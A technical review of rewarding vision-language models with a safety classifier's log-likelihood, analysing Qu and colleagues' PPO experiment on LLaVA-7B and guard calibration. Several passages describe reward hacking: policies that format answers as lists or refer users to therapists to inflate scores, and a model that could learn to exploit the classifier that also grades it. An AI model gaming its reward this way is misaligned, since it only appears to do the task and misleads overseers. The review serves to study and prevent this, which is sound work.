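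The hard label gives the same reward to every answer above its threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues show that answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model at every β. "No." and "No, because..." therefore stay at one to three, and the model continues to explain its answers. In this example, that is an advantage over the log-likelihood, whose optimum shifts towards whichever correct answer the classifier classifies most confidently.

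### Adding log-likelihoods

Developers usually want answers with several good properties, such as being both harmless and helpful. If each property has its own classifier, the sum of the log-likelihoods is

log q₁ + log q₂ = log(q₁ × q₂)

If the two judgements are independent, q₁ × q₂ is the probability that the answer is good on both properties. With β = 1, the optimum is then the reference model conditioned on the answer being good on both. Wang and colleagues describe this as a logical AND.

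Their example compares an answer that scores 0.9 for both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that scores 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The logits sum to 4.39 for both answers, so a logit reward does not distinguish them. Summing log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45 and so favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. A refusal that scores 0.99 for harmlessness and 0.05 for helpfulness has a product of 0.05. Adding plain probabilities gives weaker protection against unbalanced answers. For example, Han's reward for benign requests gives an answer 0.35 for not refusing, even if it is useless.

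This assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, learning that a judge found the answer helpful would not change the probability that it is harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness may well still be correlated across answers. Two classifiers for overlapping kinds of harm, such as violence and weapons, could easily violate the assumption, and adding their outputs would count the same doubt twice.

With two properties at 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the true joint probability must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the error is small. With ten properties at 0.9, the product is 0.35, while the true value could be as high as 0.9. A reward that adds up ten harm categories may therefore penalize borderline answers far more than the probabilities justify. Weighting the properties differently also rules out reading the product as a joint probability, because the optimum then contains each q raised to a different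 power.

### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on text-only models in 2024. Their classifiers learned from pairwise comparisons rather than from single answers marked good or bad. In such a reward model, σ(r₁ − r₂) is the probability that people prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂. Only differences between scores mean anything, so "good" needs a standard of comparison. They called an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score r_ref, which gives the reward

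u = log σ(r − r_ref)

For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference value was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt.

The experiments used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. Half the data was used to train a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property, and the other half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with PPO. The experiments repeated the training with many values of β and compared the transformed reward u with the raw score r. The evaluation used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to choose the better answer.

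On each property alone, the policies trained on u had higher win rates than those trained on r at the same distance from the starting model, according to both judges. They also had fewer very low and very high scores. Policies trained on the raw score learned shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list to seem helpful or telling the user to consult a therapist or lawyer to seem harmless. Policies trained on u used these shortcuts much less often.

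An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both with reinforcement learning and when picking the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples instead. Those samples stay close to the starting model, where there is little reward hacking, so the paper attributes that part of the gain to the AND effect.

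That comparison tested the log-sigmoid reward against raw scores, not against the probability σ(r − r_ref), so it does not show that the logarithm improves on the probability itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's. The length-corrected win rate was 70.8% with the probability, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid reward and 0.1% with the raw score. At 47.6%, the log-sigmoid policy was slightly worse than the starting model.

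Fu and colleagues attribute the probability's success to its bounded range, which makes it easier for PPO's second network to predict. The formula for the optimum does not account for this effect. However, Fu and colleagues used only one penalty, β = 0.005, while Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.02 to 0.14 in their helpfulness runs with the log-sigmoid reward. A stronger penalty might therefore have narrowed the difference. Neither study used images or a safety classifier trained on single answers.

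### Testing the premises

The theoretical case for the log-likelihood reward is that it trains a model to answer as the reference model would, given that the answer is good. It needs four premises:

- q is the true probability that the answer is good.
- The reference model gives good answers often enough.
- The developers have a reason for their choice of β.
- The training algorithm reaches the optimum.

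With enough data and capacity, a classifier trained with cross-entropy would output true probabilities for answers like those in its training data. Real guard models tend to be overconfident, and the policy's answers change during training. A classifier error does more damage when β is smaller. Suppose "No." and "No, because..." should both get q = 0.95, but the classifier gives "No." 0.98. This inflates the probability of "No." relative to the explained answer by 3% at β = 1, by 36% at β = 0.1, and by a factor of 22 at β = 0.01. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier only supports conditioning on its own label, which in a label-matched design means that the verdict is right, regardless of the reasons given for it.

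The reference model also limits the optimum. An answer that the reference model never gives has zero weight at every β. If the reference model answers a certain prompt correctly only once in 10,000 attempts, with the same q values as before, the optimum at β = 1 is still wrong 99.5% of the time. A much smaller β would correct the optimum, but the policy would rarely sample the correct answer and so would have little to learn from. Training on this objective also does not favour rare answers over common ones that the classifier scores equally. A VLM that seldom gives careful explanations before training is therefore unlikely to start because of this reward.

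Bayes' rule gives a reason to set β = 1, but hardly anyone does. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues used it in their experiments on mathematics. With a log-likelihood reward, β = 0.001 would raise q to the power of 1,000, and the example's optimum would be practically all "No." Wang and colleagues' exponents were smaller but still well above 1, ranging from about 3.5 to 70 across all their runs with transformed rewards.

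*ARMOR* (2026) calls β = 1 an extreme penalty that suppresses every kind of change. How extreme it is depends on the scale of the reward, because a reward between 0 and 1 can offset much less of the penalty than a log-likelihood that can fall by several units. In practice, developers tune β. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which rewards text-only models for confident answers instead of using a classifier, reports that the models resisted 93.6% of attacks at β = 0.01 and 98.3% at β = 0.005. Tuning β this way is sensible, but the trained model is no longer the reference model conditioned on a single label. Korbak and colleagues themselves say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such choices.

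Whether training reaches the optimum depends partly on how the program implements the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines the usual estimate of the KL divergence, which is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's on sampled answers. When the program subtracts this estimate from the reward, as PPO normally does, the updates point in the right direction on average. When it adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the penalty has no effect on average. In training on mathematics problems, the first method was stable and the second was often unstable. GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss, and the resulting updates also depart from the objective.

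Even a correct implementation may stop short of the optimum. The network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and covering all the good answers sometimes improves the objective only slightly. In the example, a policy that always says "No, because..." scores −1.26 at β = 1, so it already achieves most of the possible gain from −2.36 to −0.93. *ARMOR* attributes collapse onto a few shortcuts to the penalty, which penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference model but does not directly penalize dropping valid ones. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that a flexible enough model can match a varied target under this penalty, and that the usual problem is a small β, which makes the target itself narrow.

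Random noise in the updates can also reduce variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study training in which the target depends on the current policy, as happens when there is no fixed reference model. With a hard-label reward, ideal updates would keep the correct answers in the same relative proportions. Real updates are noisy, so those proportions drift, and variety tends to fall over many steps. They prove a version of this, under certain conditions, for training in which every answer gets the same reward and there is nothing to learn. They propose a KL penalty only on the distribution among correct answers. In the three-answer example, it would discourage the model from dropping its explanations but would not penalize it for abandoning "Yes, it is fine".

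## An experiment that trained a vision-language model on a classifier's loss

Qu and colleagues ran the main experiment that used a classifier's cross-entropy loss as the safety reward for a VLM, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They wanted to fix a problem they had measured in eight VLMs, which called only 14% to 70% of a set of harmful images unsafe but called the same content unsafe 79% to 95% of the time when a question described it in words.

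### The dataset

The images came from *UnsafeBench*, an earlier project in which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched a large collection of web images (LAION-5B) and a gallery of AI-generated ones (Lexica) for harmful content. They labelled 6,098 of the results safe and 4,048 unsafe. More than half of the unsafe images were AI-generated.

To build the new dataset, UnsafeConcepts, Qu and colleagues split the definitions of nine categories of harm into 75 concepts, such as "Confederate flag", "cyberbullying" and "self-cutting". For each concept, they retrieved the 50 closest unsafe images with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. Three experts then checked whether each image clearly showed its concept, and 1,567 of the 3,750 images passed.

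The experts checked only whether each image matched its concept. The harmfulness labels came from UnsafeBench, and some of its concepts are debatable, such as "graffiti" and "smoking cessation". LLaVA-7B was marked wrong for calling 32 smoking cessation images safe. A VLM could therefore count as misaligned for classifying a poster about quitting smoking as safe.

### What the eight models got wrong

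Each model answered five questions about every image, such as whether it was safe to view on social media or to generate with AI. In the text version, the model received a blank image and a question that named the concept: "If an image shows [concept], is it safe for viewing on social media?" In a separate multiple-choice test, the model had to select which of four concepts an image showed.

| VLM | Correct concept chosen | Images called unsafe | Descriptions called unsafe |
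|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53% | 36% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45% | 52% | 85% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 61% | 14% | 79% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |
| LLaVA-13B | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 95% | 42% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 90% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that most of the models recognise the content of an image but fail to judge it as unsafe. For example, LLaVA-7B, the model they later trained, chose the right concept for 93% of the images but called only 37% of them unsafe. It did worst on conspiracy theories and other deceptive content, where it called 8% of the images unsafe.

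The multiple-choice test probably overstates what the models detect, though. A model might pick "cyberbullying" from a list but not mention it unprompted. Given a picture of a person at a laptop with the words "You Loser", LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop and approved the image. The multiple-choice scores also exclude the third of answers that gave no valid option, often because the model refused.

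The text test is also easier than it looks, because a phrase like "sexual harassment" already contains the judgement and the test has no harmless descriptions. A model that rejected everything would score 100%. Qu and colleagues also asked questions that gave an acceptable use for each concept, such as showing a Confederate flag in a historical documentary. LLaVA-7B accepted only 6.5% of these uses when the concept was in text, so much of its 95% score on the text test may come from rejecting alarming words in any context. When the question described a risky use, the model rejected 95% of the images and all of the descriptions, and the gap between images and text almost disappeared.

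Later studies with better controls still support the distinction between seeing and judging. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. They asked three newer VLMs whether a proposed action was safe, and separately asked about the visual detail, such as whether the light was red. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it answered the question about the visual detail correctly. The models lost information about these hazards between the image tokens and the text that followed them. Strengthening the attention from that text to the relevant image tokens recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards.

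Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap with moral dilemmas. When the dilemmas were given as text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of sacrificing some people to save others rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the number it could save increased. When the same dilemmas were given as images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Most models gave answers close to their text results when they worked from their own captions of the images, so the captions had kept the information they needed.

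In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), replacing images with captions made only one of three VLMs safer, and only by about 5%. Many of the dangers in that benchmark are small visual details that captions leave out. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes both kinds of failure. In one example, a VLM helps a user invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands" and overlooks evidence in the photograph that the friend may not be able to play that way.

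A reward for correct verdicts should work best when the model already recognises the content and so sometimes judges it correctly. It gives much weaker guidance to a model that never notices the relevant detail.

### The training set-up

The reward was the log-likelihood from the RoBERTa classifier that had sorted the answers in the measurement, plus the length bonus:

R(x, y) = log q(c* | y) + γ · ℓ(y)

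Qu and colleagues set the bonus weight γ to 4. The classifier's 480 labelled answers included 60 from each of the eight VLMs.

They trained LLaVA-7B with PPO on about 2,500 images, made up of 80% of the UnsafeConcepts images and an equal number of safe images from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs of objects and animals. They used the same five questions as in the measurement. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training took a little over 300 steps, with 32 examples per batch and four passes through the data.

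The objective had a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and an entropy bonus with weight λ = 0.02. Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x), which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers, so the bonus encourages variety. It also changes the policy that training aims for. Collecting the terms in log π gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ R(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (β + λ) log π(y) ]

and the same argument as for the KL penalty alone leads to

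π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp( R(y) / (β+λ) )

With these coefficients, the formula raises the reference model's probability to the power 0.83 and the classifier's to the power 8.3, and multiplies them by a factor for the length bonus. The target is therefore quite far from the reference model conditioned on a correct verdict, and it favours long answers. The formula only approximates what the training aimed for, because PPO programs usually compute entropy token by token.

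### Results

The comparison included two other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Both need example answers, for which Qu and colleagues used a fixed template that gave the verdict, named the concept and called it harmful or harmless. For DPO, the rejected answer was the same template with the opposite verdict.

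The main test set had 345 unsafe images from UnsafeConcepts and 345 safe ones from ImageNet. The variety score in the table is 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a model's answers share.

| Measure | Original | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.736 | 0.977 | 0.648 | 0.903 |
| Accuracy on safe images | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| Accuracy on unsafe images | 0.510 | 0.974 | 0.313 | 0.884 |
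| Variety of answers | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.221 |
| Soundness, human rating (1–5) | 3.20 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 4.66 |
| Informativeness, human rating (1–5) | 4.31 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 4.68 |
| General ability, MME | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| General ability, LLaVABench | 0.629 | 0.373 | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| Accuracy on SMID | 0.674 | 0.630 | 0.586 | 0.718 |
| Accuracy on NSFW | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.936 | 0.996 |

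PPO reduced the share of unsafe images that LLaVA-7B approved from 49% to 12%, but raised the share of harmless images it rejected from 3.8% to 7.8%. SFT was more accurate on both kinds of image, so on this evidence it is the better choice for anyone who only needs a verdict. But the SFT model's answers all followed the template, and SFT damaged the model's other abilities much more than PPO did. On LLaVABench, a set of 60 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4o, the model's score fell from 0.629 to 0.373 after SFT and to 0.591 after PPO. Its score on MME, which has about 2,700 yes-or-no questions, barely fell after PPO.

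The case for PPO is stronger on the two outside datasets. On SMID, a set of 2,900 morally positive or negative images, PPO raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while SFT and DPO lowered it. The NSFW set is weaker evidence because the original model already scored 95.8% on it. It also seems to consist entirely of explicit images, so a model that rejected more images of every kind would score higher too.

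In one published example, rewarding the verdict also changed the explanation. The original LLaVA-7B misidentified a picture of a Confederate flag as the national flag of the United States and approved it. After PPO, the model identified the flag correctly and explained its association with slavery and white supremacy. The reward never included the name of the concept, so the model must already have had this knowledge. Perhaps learning to start with "No" was enough to change the explanation, since each later word depends on the words before it. The same mechanism could lead the model to invent a reason for rejecting a harmless image.

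### Changing the coefficients

Qu and colleagues repeated the training with different values of each coefficient:

- **Length bonus (0, 2, 4 and 6).** Accuracy and general ability barely changed, but low values produced short, repetitive answers. The correlation between the bonus and the variety score was 0.938, with a reported p-value of 0.01. Four points alone would give a p-value of about 0.06, so the calculation may have included other runs or checkpoints.
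- **Entropy bonus (0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1).** The highest value clearly reduced accuracy on unsafe images, and it also lowered the variety of answers that it was supposed to increase. General ability fell too, especially on LLaVABench.
- **KL weight (0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2).** Results were stable across this range, and the highest value preserved LLaVABench scores best.

The results for the length bonus are the most useful, because they suggest that training on the log-likelihood alone was enough for the model to learn the verdict, and that the bonus kept it writing explanations. Qu and colleagues credit the KL penalty with protecting the model's general ability. That is plausible, but they did not train a model without the penalty, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of PPO itself.

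### The classifier that gave the reward also scored the test

The classifier that supplied the reward also produced the accuracy figures for the main test and both outside datasets. PPO trained the model to write text that this classifier labels as the correct verdict, so if the model learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, its test score would rise too. SFT and DPO did not train against the classifier, so they lacked this advantage. The classifier's 99% accuracy is only partly reassuring because it applies to answers from the eight original VLMs, not to answers from a model trained to score well on it.

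The human ratings are the best check on whether the model mostly learned to fool the classifier. Qu and colleagues rated a sample of 100 answers per method for soundness (a factually correct and ethical answer) and informativeness (a specific explanation of the concept). PPO's soundness rating of 4.66 agrees well with its accuracy score, so the model is unlikely to have mostly learned to fool the classifier.

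However, the ratings seem to cover only part of the sample. The average of 100 whole-number ratings has at most two decimal places, but the paper reports averages such as 4.311 and 1.978. All of the averages fit 45 ratings per method, or 44 for PPO. They also follow each model's accuracy on unsafe images much more closely than its overall accuracy. For instance, the original model's average of 3.20 is what it would get if 55% of its answers earned a 5 and the rest a 1. Its accuracy was 51% on unsafe images and 74% overall. The averages most likely include only the unsafe images in the sample. In that case, they confirm that PPO helped with unsafe images but provide no evidence on whether it rejected more harmless ones.

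The gain in informativeness is also less certain than the gain in soundness. PPO scored 0.37 points above the original model, which is only about twice the standard error with 45 ratings. The researchers did the rating themselves and do not mention hiding which method produced each answer. SFT's template would have made hiding it nearly impossible anyway.

Qu and colleagues released the trained models, the classifiers and the evaluation scripts. Other researchers could therefore settle the question about the classifier with little effort, by generating new answers and having different people or a different classifier judge them.

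### Safe and unsafe images came from different places

The safe images are probably the weakest part of the design. They are ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the unsafe images came from searches of the web and an AI art gallery. A model could do well by learning that images that look like AI art, memes or dramatic scenes are unsafe, and that plain photographs of dogs and teapots are safe. *UnsafeBench* reports similar visible differences in its own dataset, where the AI-generated images are noisier and more complex than the real ones and often have an artistic style or a grid layout.

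The same dataset had 6,098 safe images from the same searches, which would have made a much harder test. People also found that task difficult, with only moderate agreement between the UnsafeBench annotators (kappa 0.47), so SFT's 97.7% accuracy on the easier test set does not show near-perfect judgement. SFT scored below the original model on SMID, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise where images came from. PPO improved on SMID, so it must have learned something more general, but its 72% there is still well below 90%.

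*Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests this concern more directly. An image editor removed only the harmful part of each picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, which produced 62 pairs of nearly identical safe and unsafe images. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on ordinary labelled images raised its F1 score on UnsafeBench from 42 to 62, but its score on the edited pairs fell slightly, from 49 to 46, and did not improve under any of the five sets of rules. Adding edited pairs to the training brought that score back to 49. The test is small, and two of its rule sets are deliberately strange, but it shows that a large gain on a standard benchmark need not improve a model's judgement of fine details.

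The main test also reused the training questions and the 75 training concepts, so it measures performance on new images of familiar concepts. Qu and colleagues don't report testing the trained model on the questions about acceptable uses. The original LLaVA-7B already rejected most acceptable uses, and training it to give the same verdict on an image regardless of the setting could easily make it reject more.

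### What the comparison leaves open

PPO might compare less favourably with stronger baselines. SFT's answers are dull because of the template. DPO's poor result is stranger, because its accuracy on unsafe images fell from 51% to 31% even though every training pair favoured the correct verdict. The preferred and rejected templates differed in only a few words, and neither resembled LLaVA's normal answers, which may have made them poor training material.

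Qu and colleagues could have run a fairer baseline by sampling several answers from LLaVA-7B for each image and fine-tuning the model on those the classifier marked as correct. They could also have paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so that DPO trained on answers the model had produced itself. Both methods would have used the same classifier and labels as PPO, without a template. If these methods had matched PPO's results, reinforcement learning would have been unnecessary.

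The experiment also did not compare the log-likelihood with a hard label. A classifier that is right 99% of the time probably gives most answers a probability close to 0 or 1, so the log-likelihood reward would mostly be either about zero for a correct verdict or a large negative number for a wrong one. A reward of 1 or 0 might have worked nearly as well. Lee and colleagues' text-only comparison suggests that a graded score can help, but some of that benefit may have come from avoiding GRPO groups with identical rewards, a problem that PPO does not have.

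All training runs used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Newer VLMs may start with a smaller gap and have less to gain.

### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment as of December 2026. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* comes closest. It used GRPO with a hard-label version of a similar reward. The paper compares its model with QwenGuard-7B, an SFT model trained on the same data:

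| Test | Base model | SFT (QwenGuard-7B) | Hard-label RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuardBench (same source as the training data) | 57 | 85 | 72 |
| UnsafeBench | 42 | 44 | 62 |
| General ability, four benchmarks | 57 | 36 | 57 |

Qu and colleagues also found that SFT does better on data like its training set, while reinforcement learning does better on other data and preserves general ability. Seeing the same pattern with a newer model and a different dataset makes their result on PPO and SFT more credible. But it weakens the case for the log-likelihood in particular, because a reward without any classifier probabilities produced the same benefits. The benefits may come mainly from training a model on its own answers.

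The same paper also found a large gain from training that involved no verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL wrote captions for about 100,000 unsafe images, and another model restored the harmful details that the captions left out. Fine-tuning on the result raised the F1 score on UnsafeBench from 42 to 67, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 72. Training a VLM to describe harmful content may therefore matter more than rewarding its final judgement. However, general ability fell by about four points.

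*HumblePRM* (2026) builds the distinction between seeing and judging into the reward. Its reward model was trained on 3,000 reasoning traces, with separate correct-or-incorrect labels for what the VLM saw, how it weighed the evidence and how it responded. The reward model can therefore penalise a VLM for misreading an image even when the final verdict is right, which Qu and colleagues' classifier cannot do. The training data also include images too ambiguous to support either verdict, whereas every image in Qu and colleagues' training set was either safe or unsafe.

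*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that VLMs whose internal vectors for images and text lie further apart give more unsafe answers. The distance appears when the model first learns to connect images with text, and later fine-tuning does not remove it. Reducing the distance at that first stage cut the rate of unsafe answers by up to 24.3%, without a safety classifier or a reward.

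## Calibration: whether the classifier's probabilities can be trusted

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the answers it labels "safe" with 90% confidence, 90% are safe. Calibration matters more for the log-likelihood reward than for a content filter, which only checks whether the probability passes a threshold. The reward is the logarithm of the probability, and training on it produces the reference model conditioned on the answer being good only if that probability is correct.

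### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers run the classifier on labelled examples and record its confidence in each label it chooses. They sort the examples into bins of similar confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of labels that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

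Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Labels that were right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70–90% | 20 | 80% | 70% | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 points |
| 90–100% | 70 | 97% | 80% | 0.7 × 17 = 11.9 points |

The ECE is 13.9%. The classifier is overconfident, since it classifies 76 of the 100 answers correctly but has an average confidence of almost 90%.

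A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless as a reward. On a test set that is half safe and half unsafe, a classifier that assigns every answer a 50% probability of being safe has an ECE of zero. Its log-likelihood reward would be −0.69 (ln 0.5) for every answer, so the policy could not learn from it which answers are safer.

### Accuracy and ranking can hide a distorted reward

Suppose someone triples all the logits of a calibrated classifier that ranks every answer correctly. The labels and the ranking stay the same, so no test of accuracy or ranking would detect the change, but an answer that had a probability of 88% now has 99.8%.

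Real guards also show that the best ranking doesn't guarantee the best calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 text guards. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones, but seven of the other guards had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its 13.8%.

They also measured the average cross-entropy, which is more informative here because it equals minus the average log-likelihood reward when the desired label is the true one. Lower is better, and a classifier that always gives 50% scores 0.69. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 12.7% but a cross-entropy of 1.69, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard. By this measure, its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though most of its labels were right. A few extreme mistakes can cause this, because a true label given a probability of one in a million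 adds 13.8 to the sum. Such mistakes would also dominate a log-likelihood reward.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found the same problem in six general-purpose language models used as content moderators. On test items split evenly between harmful and benign, all six had a cross-entropy above 0.69. Qwen2.5-7B had the worst score, 2.44, although it gave the right label 80% of the time.

### What overconfidence does to the reward

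The table shows the log-likelihood reward from a calibrated classifier and from one whose logits are three times too large.

| Calibrated logit | Calibrated q | Reward | Reward with the logit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 | −9.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | −6.00 |
| +2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| +3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.0001 |

Overconfidence widens the differences between bad answers and shrinks those between good ones. When the logits are tripled, the gap between the two bad answers grows from 0.92 to 3.00, while the gap between the two good answers falls from 0.078 to 0.002. Hu estimates that the logits of the six general-purpose models were between 2.7 and 9 times too large, which puts tripling near the low end of the range.

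For a bad answer, the log-likelihood is almost equal to the logit, so tripling the logits changes the optimum in nearly the same way as dividing β by three. This can eliminate acceptable answers. If a calibrated classifier gives each answer in a set q = 0.12, about one in eight of them is good. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies each answer's weight by 0.12, but with tripled logits the factor is 0.0025, so the policy almost never gives even the good ones.

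GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which corrects for a change in their overall scale but not for the distortion caused by inflated logits. In a group of four answers with logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the two best answers have advantages of 0.96 and 0.74. Tripling the logits changes these advantages to 0.83 and 0.81, so training barely favors the best answer over the second best.

### How well calibrated text guards are

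Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the best average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the best on answers, at 11.4%. The worst averages were about 28% on both. Several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

Liu and colleagues' most important result for reinforcement learning is that a guard's calibration error varied with the model that wrote the answer. They grouped answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9% on answers from Qwen and 37% on answers from Koala. MD-Judge's ranged from 14% to 26%. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the groups are small and ECE tends to come out too high in small samples. They suggest that guards generalise poorly when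 their training answers all come from one model.

Reinforcement learning is meant to change a VLM's answers, so a guard that is well calibrated on the answers it gives before training may be poorly calibrated on those it gives a few hundred steps later.

A change of wording alone can change the score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. The corresponding log-likelihood rewards are −0.02 and −0.89. The optimal policy would therefore favour the first refusal by an extra factor of 2.4 at β = 1 and about 6,000 at β = 0.1, so the policy would learn to use the phrasing that the guard scores higher.

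Pinneri and Louizos also generated paraphrases of many answers and scored them with six guards. When a guard had confidently labelled the original answer unsafe, it labelled at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the same small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases. Without a stricter filter, only 64% of the pairs it accepted on a standard test were close enough in meaning.

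The prompt can also affect an answer's score. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39 and WildGuard's by 0.29. The average for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging answers, changed by less than 0.01. This flaw probably matters less in a reward than in a filter, because training compares answers to the same prompt, and an equal penalty on all of them cancels out.

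Newer text guards are not clearly better calibrated than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 and earlier. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 from 2024 had an ECE of 9.5%, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, had 12.7% and 13.8%. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE, 8.8%. It estimates how probable the text is under each label and compares the two estimates, whereas most guards predict a label from the text. In its standard setting it needs six passes per answer, which would slow down training.

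Dedicated guards still seem to give better-calibrated probabilities than general-purpose models. Hu found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13% for four guards and 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Averages can also hide which kind of content a model misjudges. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, so a reward based on its probabilities would heavily penalise many harmless answers.

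These problems are smaller for Qu and colleagues' label-matched classifier. It was 99% accurate on the test answers, so overconfidence could have added at most about one percentage point to its ECE there. Its rare mistakes could still have produced very large penalties.

### Guards that accept images

As of December 2026, there seems to be only one published expected calibration error (ECE) for an image-text guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads the image, the request and the answer and outputs a probability of harm in one pass. That is better than any average in the studies of text guards, but those studies used different tests, and Na tested ResponseGuard on only one family of benchmarks.

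ResponseGuard made more mistakes on images than on text, with error rates of 20.1% and 15.3%, but it was also less confident on images, averaging 83.5% compared with 89.5% on text. It was therefore overconfident by about 4 percentage points on images and 5 on text, so its calibration was no worse on images.

A guard that reasons before giving its verdict looks much less suitable. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL were practically 0 or 1. The guard's written reasoning has already determined the verdict, so the probability of the last token reflects almost no uncertainty. The logarithm of such a score is either about zero or a very large penalty.

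General VLMs can give probabilities that are just as extreme. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 ordinary questions about images. The model's average confidence was 99.9%, but it got only 55.6% right. On a second, easier dataset, it was just as confident and got 91.1% right. Neither dataset tested safety, but developers build image guards from this model, and safety training may not correct its overconfidence.

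### Doubt and disagreement

Calibration assumes that each answer has a correct label, but sometimes people understand an answer and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A classifier might give an answer a probability of 0.5 because the answer's meaning is unclear, or because half the annotators in its training data had stricter rules. The reward is −0.69 in both cases. More context would help only if the meaning is unclear; if the annotators disagreed about the rules, the developers need to decide which rules to use.

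Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", is an attempt to deal with this. To create it, the Qwen team split their training data in half. On each half they trained a stricter and a more permissive model by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. Where the two models disagreed, the example became "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows why this is useful. The table gives the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter guard on two sets of prompts:

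| How "controversial" counts | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe (strict) | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| As safe (loose) | 76.0 | 81.3 |

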